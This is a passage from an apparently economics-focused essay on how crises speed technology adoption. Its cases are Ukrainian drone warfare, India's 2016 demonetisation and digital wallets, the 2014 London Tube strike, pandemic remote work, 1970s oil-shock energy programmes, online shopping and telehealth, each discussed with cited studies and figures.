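When Biddle wrote in 2023, some observers attributed 80 to 90% of Ukrainian casualties to artillery. By March 2025, according to a newspaper report that OSW cites, drones were causing 70 to 80% of Russian casualties. If both figures are roughly right, the main weapon of the war changed in under two years.

Later estimates are similar. In January 2026, *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026) attributed 60% of Russian losses to FPV drones alone, and Army Technology (2026) attributed 75 to 80% of all combat deaths to unmanned systems. The Ukrainian General Staff's figures for September 2026 give about 70%. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, gave 95% that month, according to *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026), but he was counting strikes, many of which hit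 equipment or positions.

Most of these numbers come from Ukraine and may be too high, because drones, unlike shells, film their own hits, and Ukrainian units earn rewards for hits they can prove. Even so, the Kyiv Independent reports that drones now cause the vast majority of casualties on both sides.

### Why use rose so fast

Ukrainian troops began flying drones in 2014, at first to watch the enemy and direct artillery. The army came to depend on them only eight years later, when Russia's full-scale invasion made them more useful.

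The security council describes FPV drones, which appeared at the front in 2023, as a response to the shortage of artillery shells. A commander with plenty of shells will compare drones with shells, but one who has run out only needs drones to be better than nothing. The loss of natural rubber in 1942 made synthetic rubber attractive in the same way.

Drones were also cheap, at about $400 for an FPV drone in early 2024. Ukrainians first assembled them from commercial racing drones, using parts that Chinese factories already made for civilians. Hobbyists had in effect paid for much of the early fall in costs as manufacturers gained experience. Ukraine still depends on Chinese supply. In 2024 it imported nearly 600,000 light drones from China, 98% of its imports in that class.

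The state did not buy enough drones at first, so volunteers raised money for them and often built them at home. OSW counts 41 new aerospace companies in 2022, 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024, and drones account for almost all of the growth. Many small makers are harder for Russian missiles to destroy than one large factory, and they can adapt a drone to what a particular unit asks for. Adaptation matters because, as an analyst told Army Technology, new countermeasures can make even the best models redundant within weeks. A supplier that took five years to fulfil a contract would deliver obsolete drones.

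Ukraine then built this feedback into its purchasing. Units earn points for hits confirmed on video and exchange the points for more drones and other equipment, according to the Kyiv Independent. Since June 2025, brigades in key sectors have also ordered FPV drones directly from selected makers through an online platform. Delivery takes six to ten days on average.

Decentralised buying has drawbacks. Ukraine's drone branch operates more than 250 models of varying quality. The government introduced certification rules in December 2024 to address this, but they slowed deliveries and created opportunities for corruption. An industry expert complained to Army Technology that the points system gives no credit for lives saved by sensors that detect attacks.

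Government money still mattered, as it did for penicillin, and by 2025 there was too little of it to keep the factories running at full capacity. NV's *За год в Украине кодифицировали более 500 новых образцов БПЛА* (2026) reports that Ukraine's arms industry could have produced $35 billion worth of weapons in 2025 but produced $12 billion. In 2022, its capacity and output were both about $1 billion.

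### An enemy that copies

When one army adopts a useful weapon, its enemy comes under more pressure to adopt it too, because an army without the weapon may have to fight one that has it. A farmer who ignored hybrid corn, by contrast, mainly hurt his own income.

Suppose that adopting drones uses 1 unit of an army's resources. If only one side has drones, that side gains 3 units and the other loses 3. If both have them, the advantages cancel out.

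| | Enemy has no drones | Enemy has drones |
|---|---|---|
| Army does not adopt | 0 | −3 |
| Army adopts | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

Adopting is better in both columns, so both armies adopt, and each ends up with −1 instead of the 0 it would have had if neither adopted. People who worry about a race to build advanced AI often describe the same structure. The payoffs in Ukraine were less even, because drones make attacking harder and Ukraine was mostly defending. But the example explains how a weapon can spread through two armies without giving either a lasting advantage, which is how War on the Rocks described small drones in March 2024. By then Russia had copied Ukraine's FPVs and was making more of them.

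Ukraine also copied Russia. In 2023 Ukraine tried drones guided by a cable, which jamming cannot affect, and then dropped the idea. Russia introduced its own in the summer of 2024 and used them in large numbers from early 2025, when they helped push Ukrainian forces out of Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine's army received its first cable-guided drones in April 2025.

The two armies copied each other's organisation as well as equipment. Ukraine created a separate drone branch in June 2024, and Russia followed. Forces News (2026) cites a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that Russia had 80,000 soldiers in drone units at the start of 2026 and planned to have 165,000 by the end of the year. Russia relies more on central direction than Ukraine does. According to the Washington Examiner's *How drone warfare developed in Ukraine in 2025*, Russia's elite Rubikon unit could expand quickly, while Ukraine's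 looser structure adapted well but was harder to expand and coordinate. An army can therefore use drones heavily without Ukraine's system of small makers and direct orders.

### Whether drones replace other weapons

Sceptics accept that both armies use drones everywhere, but doubt that this has changed war as much as the numbers suggest. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites the military analyst Amos Fox, who points out that drones cannot take or hold ground. An article in War on the Rocks argues that drones mainly substitute for weapons Ukraine lacks, and have produced a stalemate. OSW expects drones to remain a complement to conventional weapons, because artillery and guided missiles are still critical to stopping Russian breakthroughs.

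Drones cannot hold ground, but neither can artillery, and nobody considers artillery marginal for that reason. The claim that drones would not replace other weapons is right about armies as a whole, but it has become less accurate for particular tasks. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults, and that drones now do much of the tanks' work for both sides.

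Countermeasures are a stronger objection. Drawing partly on Watling and Reynolds's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, OSW estimates that 60 to 80% of FPV strikes fail to destroy their targets, and that jamming stopped up to 75% of all drones in 2024. But if each drone costs $400, a success rate of 20 to 40% means spending only $1,000 to $2,000 on drones per target destroyed. The 2022 argument against cheap drones was wrong because, although defenders found inexpensive ways to stop most of them, the ones that got through did enough damage to justify the cost of the rest.

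More drones now seem to bring smaller gains. Ukrainian forces recorded nearly 2.5 times as many drone strikes in October 2026 as in January, according to UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026). Yet the number of Russians killed or badly wounded by drones peaked at almost 34,000 in March and was slightly lower in September. Russian forces have adapted in the way Biddle described, and their assault groups, which once numbered dozens of soldiers, now often consist of a few people. But according to figures announced by the commander of Ukraine's drone branch, his units spent less per Russian casualty in November than earlier in the autumn, so Russia's countermeasures were not making those units less efficient.

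Ukraine may also suit drones unusually well. Fortifications and minefields along a front of more than 1,200 kilometres force Russian troops to move in small groups that drones can pick off, and neither side controls the air. Armed forces might rely on drones much less in a war at sea, or in one where a strong air force could destroy drone factories and crews.

### Armies at peace

Armies outside the war could buy the same civilian parts and watch public videos of what drones did in Ukraine. Comparing these armies with the two at war gives a rough idea of how much the shock mattered, as comparing districts with and without drought does for hybrid corn.

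Armies outside the war have moved much more slowly than those fighting it. In April 2025, three years into the war, Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) were still urging NATO countries to set up joint ventures with Ukraine, create regular contacts between soldiers and civilians, and offer binding contracts in return for Ukrainian expertise. In 2026, Molloy found that other countries were still learning from the war in a fragmented way. UA.NEWS reported that the Pentagon had ordered an additional 1,320 FPV drones from one Ukrainian company. By Molloy's count, Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. At that rate, its army would use up the American order in about five hours. The order was only one purchase in a larger American programme, but no army at peace is known to use drones on a scale close to Ukraine's.

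Many more countries own armed drones than in 2010, but owning a few does not mean that a country has reorganised its army around them. Molloy reports that three countries had armed drones in 2010, more than 40 in 2024 and 118 by 2026. The last jump is so large that the counts probably use different definitions.

Armies at peace also have less use for drones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the shock perfectly. Many have strong air forces, enough shells for now, and no enemy to test new models against. Comparing Ukraine before and after the full-scale invasion gives better evidence. After eight years of limited war in the east, Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year, and three years after the full-scale invasion they were making millions.

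Slow buying can also be sensible. If new countermeasures make a drone model obsolete within weeks, an army that stockpiled a million drones today might have a million useless ones when a war began. It would do better to train pilots and contract with makers who can change their designs quickly. Matlack and colleagues recommend something closer to this than to a mass purchase.

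## Temporary disruptions with lasting effects: digital payments and remote work

Ukraine's army still relies on drones because the war that made them valuable is still going on. Other shocks ended but left behind things like penicillin factories or Pakistan's high electricity tariffs. A technology's continued use is harder to explain when the old alternative has come back. In November 2016 the Indian government voided most of the country's banknotes, and shops that had started taking payments by phone kept doing so after cash returned. American offices reopened after the pandemic, but people still work from home far more than they did in 2019.

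### Why people leave a useful technology unused

People may not know how good a technology is because they have never tried it. Trying it takes time, and it may be no better than what they do now, which works well enough. A disruption that blocks the usual option forces them to try something else, and some will prefer it.

People may also be waiting for each other. A shop gains little from accepting phone payments if no customers pay by phone, and customers have little reason to install the app if no shops accept it. Economists use the term *complementarity* when a technology is worth more to each user as more people use it. A disruption can solve the problem by making them all switch at once. Better information does not solve it, because nobody gains by going first, even if everyone knows they would all gain by switching together.

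The two explanations predict different patterns of adoption after a disruption ends. If the disruption only made people try the technology, it should soon stop gaining new users. With complementarity, the first users make the technology more attractive to others, so new users may keep joining long afterwards.

### Forced trial: the London Underground strike

Workers on the London Underground went on strike for 48 hours from the evening of 4 February 2014, closing 171 of the 270 stations for at least part of that time. The strike is an unusually clean test of what happens when people are forced to try an alternative, because a train route does not become more useful when other people take it, so complementarity cannot explain any lasting change in how people travelled.

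Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card records to follow 18,113 commuters from 19 January to 15 February. All of them had travelled in the morning rush hour on every ordinary working day and on at least one strike day. The economists identified each person's usual pair of stations, then compared commuters who used a different pair during the strike with those who did not. This comparison controls for anything that affected both groups equally, such as the weather.

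Before the strike, commuters made their usual journey on about 84% of mornings. After it, that share fell by about one percentage point among people who had kept to their route during the strike, and by nearly seven points among those who had not.

The economists also looked separately at commuters who had made exactly the same journey every morning before the strike. On 14 February, the last working day in the data, those who had left their route during the strike were 5.4 percentage points more likely to make a different journey than those who had not. So the strike had apparently caused about one in twenty of those who left their route to switch. The records end eight days after the strike, so they don't show whether these commuters later went back.

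The true share may be lower, because people partly chose whether to leave their usual route, and those with a good alternative nearby were more likely both to try it and to keep it. Comparing people whose usual station closed with everyone else avoids most of this problem and gives an estimate of 2.6 points. That estimate is probably too low, because the comparison counts people as unaffected if the only closed station on their route was the one where they changed trains.

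Commuters had missed better routes partly because they lacked information. The Underground map distorts distances, and the strike generally had a stronger effect on people who lived where the distortion was greater. Larcom and colleagues estimate that, for the average commuter, trying the best untested route for one day was worth about £380 over four years. Few people would put the inconvenience of a one-day trial that high, so in the version published in 2017 they doubt that the inconvenience of searching alone explains why commuters had not experimented.

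The strike may have saved time overall. It added about 4.5 minutes to each affected journey, or 18 minutes over two days of travelling both ways. Afterwards, the affected commuters saved about 20 seconds per journey on average, relative to other commuters. At 40 seconds a day, they would have made up the lost time in 27 working days if the saving lasted.

### A model of shops waiting for each other

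The number of other users matters much more for phone payments than for train routes. Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti (2023), in *Shocks and Technology Adoption*, model a market in which each shop chooses between cash and an electronic wallet, an app that lets customers pay from their phones. A shop's profit is

with cash: M

with the wallet: E + C × X

M depends on how much cash customers have. X is the share of shops that use the wallet, E is the profit from the wallet when no other shop uses it, and C is the strength of complementarity. The economists set M at 1 in normal times and estimated from Indian data that E was 0.974 and C was 0.062.

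| Share of shops using the wallet | Profit with cash | Profit with the wallet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.974 |
| 42% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.036 |

If shops compared only current profits, this market would have two stable levels of wallet use, zero and 100%. Each shop earns more with the wallet than with cash only when over 42% of shops use it, so use climbs towards 100% above that threshold and falls towards zero below it. A market can therefore stay at zero even though every shop would earn more if all of them switched.

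Crouzet and colleagues estimate that India's cash shortage cut the profit from cash by 21.5%, which made the digital wallet the better choice even where no other shop used it. They also estimate that a shop gets a chance to change its payment method about once every six months, so roughly 15% of the shops still using cash would switch each month.

Suppose a cash shortage lasts three months. A district that starts with no users reaches 39%, just short of the 42% needed for the wallet to keep spreading after cash returns, so it goes back to cash. A district that starts at 10% reaches 45%, and the wallet keeps spreading. The lasting effect of the shock thus depends on how many users the district already had, which economists call *state dependence*.

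In the full model, shops look ahead and consider how long the shortage will last and how many others will switch before they can change their own decision again. In a district with no users, the profit from cash then has to fall by about 14% before any shop switches. The supply of cash also varies at random, which leaves only one equilibrium instead of two. Over the long run, a market still spends most of its time near one of the two stable levels, zero or full adoption, and a large shock occasionally moves it from one to the other.

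### India's demonetisation

On the evening of 8 November 2016, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced that 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. They made up 86.4% of the currency in circulation by value. The government wanted to expose hidden wealth and remove counterfeit notes, not to promote digital payments. To keep the plan secret, the central bank had printed few replacement notes in advance, and currency in circulation fell by almost half in November. People could still spend the money in their bank accounts electronically. By February 2017, the supply of cash was close to normal.

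Crouzet and colleagues studied India's largest electronic wallet. Joining was free, and a shop needed only a phone and a bank account. The number of payments grew by more than 150% in the first week and then roughly doubled each week for the rest of the first month. Growth slowed when cash returned, but shops did not abandon the wallet.

National figures cannot show that the cash shortage caused this, because the government also began promoting electronic payments that winter. The economists therefore compared 512 districts, using records of about a million shops from May 2016 to June 2017. New banknotes went first to "chest banks", which store and distribute currency for the central bank. New notes reached the public more slowly in districts where these banks held a smaller share of deposits. Bank deposits also grew more in those districts that quarter, as expected if people had handed in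 old notes and could not withdraw new ones.

In a district one standard deviation more exposed to the cash shortage, the value of wallet payments rose by an extra 55% and the number of shops using the wallet by an extra 20%. The gap remained large after cash returned. More new shops also joined each month in the more exposed districts throughout the spring. Having already set up the wallet could explain why shops kept using it, but not why others were still joining months later.

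Exposed districts were smaller and more rural than the others, but the economists adjusted for these differences, and use of the wallet had grown at similar rates in both kinds of district before November. A local boom cannot explain the result either, because household spending temporarily fell in the exposed districts.

The effect also depended on how widely the wallet was already used nearby. Some large cities had more than 500 shops using it in September 2016. The rise in wallet payments was about 19% smaller for every additional 50 kilometres between a district and the nearest of these cities. Distance did not predict how fast the use of mobile phones, bank accounts or online loans grew, which suggests that the pattern was not simply due to people near these cities being keener on new technology. Crouzet and colleagues conclude that a brief shock is unlikely to have any lasting effect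 where few shops use a technology at the outset.

On average, the share of small shops using the wallet rose by about 6.5 percentage points by the end of May 2017. According to the study's model, the rise would have been about 3 points (45%) smaller without complementarity, and would already have been shrinking. The 45% figure is the study's main estimate, and it depends on how long the shortage affected shops' decisions. If the effect lasted eight months instead of three, complementarity accounts for only about 25% of the rise.

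Even with complementarity, 6.5 points is far from full adoption. The average also covers very large differences between districts, so demonetisation may have pushed some local markets past the tipping point, but it did not push the country as a whole past it.

Adoption rose much more because the government was slow to replace the notes. In the model, adoption would have risen by only about one percentage point if the cash supply had recovered in one month instead of three. A shortage half as severe that lasted twice as long would have increased long-run adoption by about 20%. These results don't justify repeating the policy, which cut India's output by around 3% according to an estimate that Crouzet and colleagues cite.

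### Other measures of the same shock

Yadav and Das (2024), in *Digital payments in India*, found insufficient evidence that demonetisation increased digital payments, but found that the first Covid-19 lockdown increased the use of some newer payment methods. They measured the value of digital transactions as a percentage of the money supply, whereas Crouzet and colleagues compared hard-hit districts with others by how many shops used one wallet and how much money passed through it.

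Both findings can be right. Suppose wallet payments grow fivefold, from 0.1% of the value of all digital payments to about 0.5%. This is a big change for the shops, but it raises the national total by only 0.4%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The wallet study is better evidence of how a shock spreads a technology among its users, while Yadav and Das address whether the shock changed payments across the whole economy. A comparison between districts cannot show this, because it leaves out any effect that all districts shared.

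Debit card use grew differently from use of the wallet. A shop needs a terminal to accept cards, and a customer has to apply to a bank to get a card. Agarwal, Kulkarni and Ritadhi (2023), in *Cash Is King*, found that card payments rose by 12% in areas where the shortage was worse and stayed higher after cash returned. But this happened only in areas that already had many terminals and bank branches, and the shortage did not lead shops to install more terminals. Agarwal and colleagues think most of the increase came from people who already had access to cards and got into the habit of using them during the shortage. This is closer to the effect of the London strike than to the snowballing growth of the wallet.

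Evidence from supermarkets also suggests that forced trial changed shoppers' behaviour. In a sample of more than 900,000 shoppers, cash use fell from 70% to 57% after demonetisation, according to IREUS's *Digital payments in Singapore*. The supermarkets had accepted digital payments all along, so wider acceptance in those stores can't explain the drop.

But learning cannot explain all of the wallet's growth. Shops that already used it in October 2016 had little left to learn, yet the number of payments they took had doubled by the following May. Crouzet and colleagues also surveyed about 430 Indians who had adopted electronic payments after demonetisation. Of these, 75% said wider use by shops or customers was an important reason for adopting them, 56% mentioned the lack of cash, and 44% had learned about the technology from friends and family. The respondents came from an online marketplace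 for small jobs, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than most Indians.

Demonetisation was only one cause of India's later success with digital payments. The Reserve Bank of India describes the country as a leader in building payment systems. Much of the growth came through one of these systems, the Unified Payments Interface. This public system, also launched in 2016, lets people send money instantly between accounts at different banks.

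### Remote work before and after the pandemic

Before the pandemic, Americans worked from home on fewer than 5% of paid days, according to HCAMag's *New study shows work from home is settling down*. Millions of people already had laptops, broadband and video calls, but many employers doubted that staff would get much done at home. The share jumped to around 60% in May 2020 and then fell. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, who have surveyed American workers every month since May 2020, put it at about 26% in July 2026 (*SWAA September 2026 Updates*, 2026). They calculate that the lasting increase equals almost 40 years of growth at the pre-pandemic rate.

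The peak overstates how far remote work spread because the survey, in its first months, calculated the share working from home only among people who were working at the time. Waiters and shop assistants who had lost their jobs dropped out of the calculation, which raised that share.

Remote work fell most steeply between 2020 and 2021, and its level still depends heavily on education. The table shows the percentage of full paid days that each group worked from home. The 2026 figures cover only part of the year.

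| Year | High school or less | Some college | Four-year degree | Graduate degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 31.4 | 39.0 | 54.5 | 59.0 |
| 2021 | 23.9 | 30.1 | 40.0 | 43.6 |
| 2022 | 20.3 | 27.6 | 37.2 | 39.5 |
| 2023 | 20.1 | 25.9 | 34.8 | 36.0 |
| 2024 | 20.3 | 25.1 | 33.8 | 36.0 |
| 2025 | 20.8 | 23.9 | 33.2 | 34.5 |
| 2026 | 19.1 | 23.1 | 30.8 | 32.7 |

### Why remote work stayed above its old level

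*Why working from home will stick* (Barrero et al., 2021) predicted that about 20% of workdays would be at home after the pandemic. This was somewhat too low, but much closer than a forecast of a full return to the office would have been.

They gave five reasons why remote work would last. Working from home had gone better than people expected, which is the same mechanism as in the London strike. Workers and firms had already bought equipment and learned to use it, and would not have to do so again. The stigma of working from home had faded. Companies were developing better tools for it because the market had suddenly grown. Some people also still wanted to avoid crowds and infection, though that can explain little of how much people work from home in 2026.

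Two of these reasons involve complementarity. An employee who asked to work from home in 2019 might have looked uncommitted, but employers can infer much less from such a request once the whole office has worked remotely. Video meetings also work better when everyone has the software and knows how to use it. The lockdowns brought about both changes in a few weeks, which no single worker could have done.

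Some Australian states had much longer and stricter lockdowns than others, so comparing them helps test whether lockdowns caused the lasting increase in remote work. *A new equilibrium* (2025) compares office workers across the states and estimates that 11 to 49% of the increase due to lockdowns remained in 2022–23. In the United States, the share of workdays spent at home rose by about 55 percentage points and is still about 21 points above its old level, so nearly two-fifths of the rise has lasted. The Australian estimate is very imprecise, but it isolates the effect of lockdowns, whereas the American figure also includes the effects of everything else that changed after 2019.

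### Why it fell from its peak

Lockdowns kept people working from home even when both they and their employers would have preferred the office. Those arrangements were the first to disappear once the rules ended. Online shopping and remote medical appointments also fell from their peaks.

Many jobs cannot be done from home. Over the year to August 2026, 62% of full-time employees in the American survey worked entirely on site, 26% worked remotely for part of the week and 12% were fully remote. Remote work is most common in finance, technology and professional services.

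Complementarity can also favour the office. A day there is worth more when colleagues are present, so as some members of a team return, the others have more reason to follow. A firm that sets shared office days can keep this benefit and still let people work at home for the rest of the week, which may be why split weeks are more common than fully remote jobs.

Workers who have worked remotely want about half a day more at home each week than they get, and employers offer fewer fully remote jobs than employees want. The current level of remote work is therefore partly a result of bargaining, and could fall if jobs became scarce and workers had less bargaining power.

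Nick Bloom, one of the economists who run the survey, said in March 2026 that remote work had settled at roughly 25% of paid days, according to Gable's *What Stanford's Nick Bloom Told 30 Workplace Leaders About Hybrid Work* (2026). Single months don't show the trend reliably, since FRED's *Work from Home Rate* (2026) gives 27.3% for December 2025 and 24.5% for January 2026. But the yearly averages for people with four-year or graduate degrees have fallen by more than three percentage points since 2023, so remote work may still be declining among the people who do it most.

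## Technologies that a crisis did not make dominant

Remote work has kept nearly two-fifths of its pandemic gains. Other technologies have kept much less of their gains from crises that looked just as favourable. The oil shocks of the 1970s are a good source of examples, because they raised the value of many substitutes for oil at once, and governments spent heavily on several.

### The oil shocks of 1973 and 1979

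In October 1973 Arab oil producers embargoed countries that had supported Israel in the Yom Kippur War, and within months the price of oil rose from about $3 to about $12 a barrel. The Iranian revolution of 1979 set off a second rise, to more than $30. Prices began to slip in 1982 and fell below $15 in 1986. Substitutes for oil therefore had about a decade to become cheap or established enough to survive without the crisis.

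| Programme | Target | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| French nuclear power | 13 reactors ordered within two years, then more | About €96 billion (2010 prices) for 58 reactors | From 8% of French electricity in 1973 to about 75% in 1990 |
| Brazilian ethanol | 10 billion litres a year | Over $6 billion in subsidies, plus tax breaks | 12.3 billion litres a year and 96% of new cars in 1985, then a collapse |
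| US synthetic fuels | 500,000 barrels a day by 1987, 2 million by 1992 | $88 billion allotted, most of it never spent | Contracts for 9,500 barrels a day by 1984, closure in 1986 |
| US solar power | 20% of energy from all renewables by 2000 | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year around 1980 | Solar well under 1% of energy in 2000 |

France had more reason to act than its neighbours. It met 70% of its energy needs with imported oil, according to Works in Progress' *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité*, while Britain and West Germany had plenty of coal. It also had a reactor ready to build. The government had abandoned a French design in 1972 after repeated technical failures, leaving the pressurised-water reactor, an American type already in use elsewhere. In 1974 the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced that the state electricity company would order 13 of them.

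Nuclear power came to dominate in France without getting cheaper overall. Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, credited the programme's success to centralised decisions, standard designs and stable regulation, but found that construction costs still rose. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, which used later figures from France's national audit office, found a smaller rise, and found that experience lowered costs somewhat among reactors of the same size and type. The Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power, disputes in *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that reactors inherently become more expensive. None of these accounts describes a fall in cost like solar power's.

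The fall in oil prices did little harm to France's nuclear programme. Most of the cost of nuclear electricity comes from building the reactor. By 1986 France had built most of its reactors and could run them cheaply, so it had no reason to go back to burning oil.

### Ethanol in Brazil

Brazil's military government launched its ethanol programme, Proálcool, in 1975. It subsidised sugar cane growers and distilleries, paid for a network to distribute the fuel to filling stations, and kept ethanol cheaper than petrol (Los Angeles Times, 2005). Carmakers designed engines that ran on ethanol alone. Sales of cars with these engines grew about as fast as hybrid corn spread through Iowa, from 0.46% of all car sales in 1979 to 26.8% in 1980 and 95.8% in 1985 (The Truth About Cars, *Dispatches Do Brasil*, 2015).

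An analyst who fitted an S-curve to those sales in 1985 would have put the ceiling near 100%, and the forecast would have looked accurate for a few years. But Brazilian ethanol cost about $40 a barrel to make, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil Moves to Cut Back Its Pioneering Alcohol Fuel Program*, and by the late 1980s oil cost less than half as much. The government reduced its price incentives and told carmakers to build fewer ethanol cars. In 1989 ethanol ran short, and drivers of ethanol-only cars could not switch to another fuel. Sales of those cars fell sharply in the 1990s.

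*The Demise of the Brazilian Ethanol Program* (Eaglin, 2019) describes how a newly elected civilian government dismantled the programme in 1990, and notes that most earlier accounts blamed the economic crisis of the 1980s. The political and economic explanations are hard to separate, because a government short of money had good reason to stop paying for a fuel that cost twice as much as oil.

Brazilian petrol still contained a large share of ethanol, and sales of the pure fuel recovered in the 2000s, when oil prices rose again and carmakers introduced "flex-fuel" engines that burn petrol, ethanol or any mixture (Rapid Transition Alliance's *The rise of Brazil's sugarcane cars*). Drivers with these engines can buy whichever fuel is cheaper that week, so they no longer have to trust the government to keep ethanol cheap for the life of the car.

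### Synthetic fuels and solar power in the United States

In 1980 the US Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support private plants that would make oil and gas from coal and shale. Its first target was 500,000 barrels a day, about 3% of American oil use. *The Death of Synfuels*, an article in Resources by the energy economist Hans Landsberg, calls even this wholly unrealistic. Meeting the target required building ten plants within seven years, each making 50,000 barrels a day. Each would have cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion, and nobody had built one of that size before.

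By 1984 the Synthetic Fuels Corporation had awarded contracts for only two projects, with a combined output of 9,500 barrels a day, or 2% of the target, according to *Synthetic Fuels Corporation's progress in aiding synthetic fuels development*. President Reagan signed a law abolishing the corporation in December 1985. Most of its support was price guarantees, which cost taxpayers nothing unless a plant produced fuel, so the failure cost much less than the $88 billion figure.

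Landsberg blames the production target, which discouraged research, and managers who judged applicants as an investment banker would. Both criticisms seem fair, but the US synthetic rubber programme of the 1940s also had to produce large tonnages quickly, and it succeeded. The bigger difference is that Japan still held the rubber plantations when the American factories opened, while oil stayed on sale throughout the 1970s and then got cheaper. Companies abandoned their synfuel projects as they lowered their oil price forecasts. South Africa, which faced embargoes as well as high prices, opened two very large coal-to-oil plants in the early 1980s and kept them running.

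The Great Plains plant in North Dakota, which turned coal into gas, shows how much depended on price. It reached commercial production in late 1984, but its private owners abandoned the project in August 1985 and defaulted on a federally guaranteed loan of $1.54 billion, according to the GAO. A power cooperative bought the plant in 1988 and ran it for decades. The technology worked, and the plant was worth running once someone else had absorbed the cost of building it.

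Solar panels also worked, but they were much too expensive. Farmer and Lafond's cost trend implies a price of about $22 a watt in 1980, in 2013 dollars. In a sunny place, one watt of capacity produces about 2 kilowatt-hours a year, or 40 over twenty years. The panel therefore cost about 55 cents per kilowatt-hour before interest and installation, while American households paid about 15 cents for grid electricity in the same dollars. Even a tripling of electricity prices would not have closed the gap. President Carter set the 20% goal in 1979, and the Reagan administration soon cut most of the money for solar research.

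### What separated the winners from the losers

The French and Brazilian programmes used technology that engineers could already build at full scale, while the synfuel programme relied on plants that nobody had tried at that size. Readiness was not enough, though, since solar panels had been on sale for years and the crisis did not make them dominant.

Unit size matters less than one might expect. Although developers build very few $4 billion plants and so learn little from them, equally large French reactors succeeded. Solar panels are tiny, yet solar power took another thirty years to start growing quickly.

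Political control explains the speed of the two programmes that scaled. The French state owned the company that ordered the reactors. Brazil's government could subsidise the crop, the fuel and the car together, so drivers and filling stations did not have to wait for each other. By contrast, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation could only make offers to private firms. But political control helps only while governments choose to use it. French governments of both left and right kept building reactors, while Brazil's first elected president in decades stopped supporting ethanol.

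Cost after oil prices fell in 1986 best explains which technologies lasted. Unlike ethanol, synthetic fuels and solar panels, finished reactors could compete with cheap oil. A forecaster in 1980 could have worked out most of this by asking what each technology would cost to run if the oil price halved.

Crises seem to produce ambitious programmes more reliably than they produce dominant technologies. *Fueled by Crisis* (Breetz, 2012) covers three American "crash programs" for alternative fuels that followed energy shocks, all with enormous budgets. One, proposed in 1975, never became law.

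### Online shopping after 2020

Lockdowns boosted online shopping much more than any oil shock boosted solar power. Online sales rose from 11.3% of US retail sales in the last quarter of 2019 to 16.1% in the second quarter of 2020, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Weekly Retail Update* (2021). The share then fell, averaging 14.4% in 2022 and 15.3% in 2023 (FRED, *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales*, 2026), and did not match its 2020 peak until the second quarter of 2025 (CME Group, 2025).

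| Measure | Before | Peak | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| US retail sales made online | 11.3% (late 2019) | 16.3% (spring 2020, revised) | 17.1% (spring 2026) |
| Online share of card spending, average of 47 economies, 2019 = 100 | 100 | 157 | 116 (April 2023) |
| Outpatient visits by video, University of Pennsylvania hospitals | About 1% | 17% (April 2020) | 4% (2024) |
| Medicare patients with at least one telehealth service | Coverage tightly restricted | 48% (2020) | 23% (2025) |

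The share in the Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026), 17.1%, is now well above its pandemic peak, but online shopping was growing before the pandemic too. Its share went from about 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2019. If it had kept gaining half a percentage point a year, it would have reached about 14.5% by 2026, and the pandemic would seem to have added 2.6 points. If it had kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would have reached about 17.4%, and the pandemic would seem to have added nothing. The second trend is more plausible for a technology still on the lower part of its S-curve. (The newest figure, nearly 18% for the third quarter of 2026 in PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026), comes from a revised series, so it does not show a jump from 17.1%.)

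International data also suggest that the pandemic had little lasting effect on online shopping. *Back to Trend* (Alcedo, Cavallo and colleagues, 2022) used Mastercard transactions from 47 economies to compare the online share of spending with each economy's trend in 2018 and 2019. Weighted by spending, the share was 3.1 percentage points above trend at the peak and 0.6 points above it in April 2023, so about a fifth of the jump remained. Two years is a short period for estimating a trend, but the pattern was similar in almost all the economies.

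Online shopping probably lost more of its gain than remote work did because people had less to learn about it. Most American shoppers had already bought things online by 2019 and knew whether they liked it. Many office workers had never worked from home for a full week, and their managers had never seen them do it.

Some companies had expected the jump to last. In July 2022 Shopify, which makes software for online shops, laid off about 1,000 people, a tenth of its staff. Its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told employees he had bet that online shopping would permanently leap ahead by five or even ten years, and said, "I got this wrong" (Fortune, 2022). He said the online share was returning to roughly where pre-pandemic data would have put it (Retail TouchPoints' *Shopify Cuts Workforce 10% as Ecommerce Demand Cools*).

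Lütke's forecast was wrong, but his decision to expand Shopify may have been reasonable. He wrote that if there was a chance of a permanent leap, the company had to expand to match it. The same reasoning justifies building a vaccine factory before the trial results are in. Still, people who had just watched a technology jump were prone to assume that growth would continue, whereas the solar forecasters kept assuming that it would stop.

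### Telehealth outside mental health care

Before March 2020, Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, paid for remote appointments only in limited circumstances, mostly in rural areas. The government lifted these limits when the pandemic began. The share of eligible patients who had at least one remote appointment fell from 48% in 2020 to 34% in 2021, 25% in 2023 and 23% in 2025, according to CMS's *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026).

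Those percentages make telehealth look more common than it is, because a patient who has one video call and nine ordinary appointments counts as a user. Counting visits gives much lower numbers. *Temporal Trends and Sociodemographic Differences in Telemedicine Utilization, 2019–2024* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 46 million outpatient visits at five hospitals in the University of Pennsylvania's system. Video visits rose sixfold, from 0.65% of the total in 2019 to 4% in 2024, but the other 96% of visits in 2024 still took place in person. Epic Research's *Telehealth Utilization*, which draws on medical records and also counts telephone appointments, gives 6.9% for April 2026.

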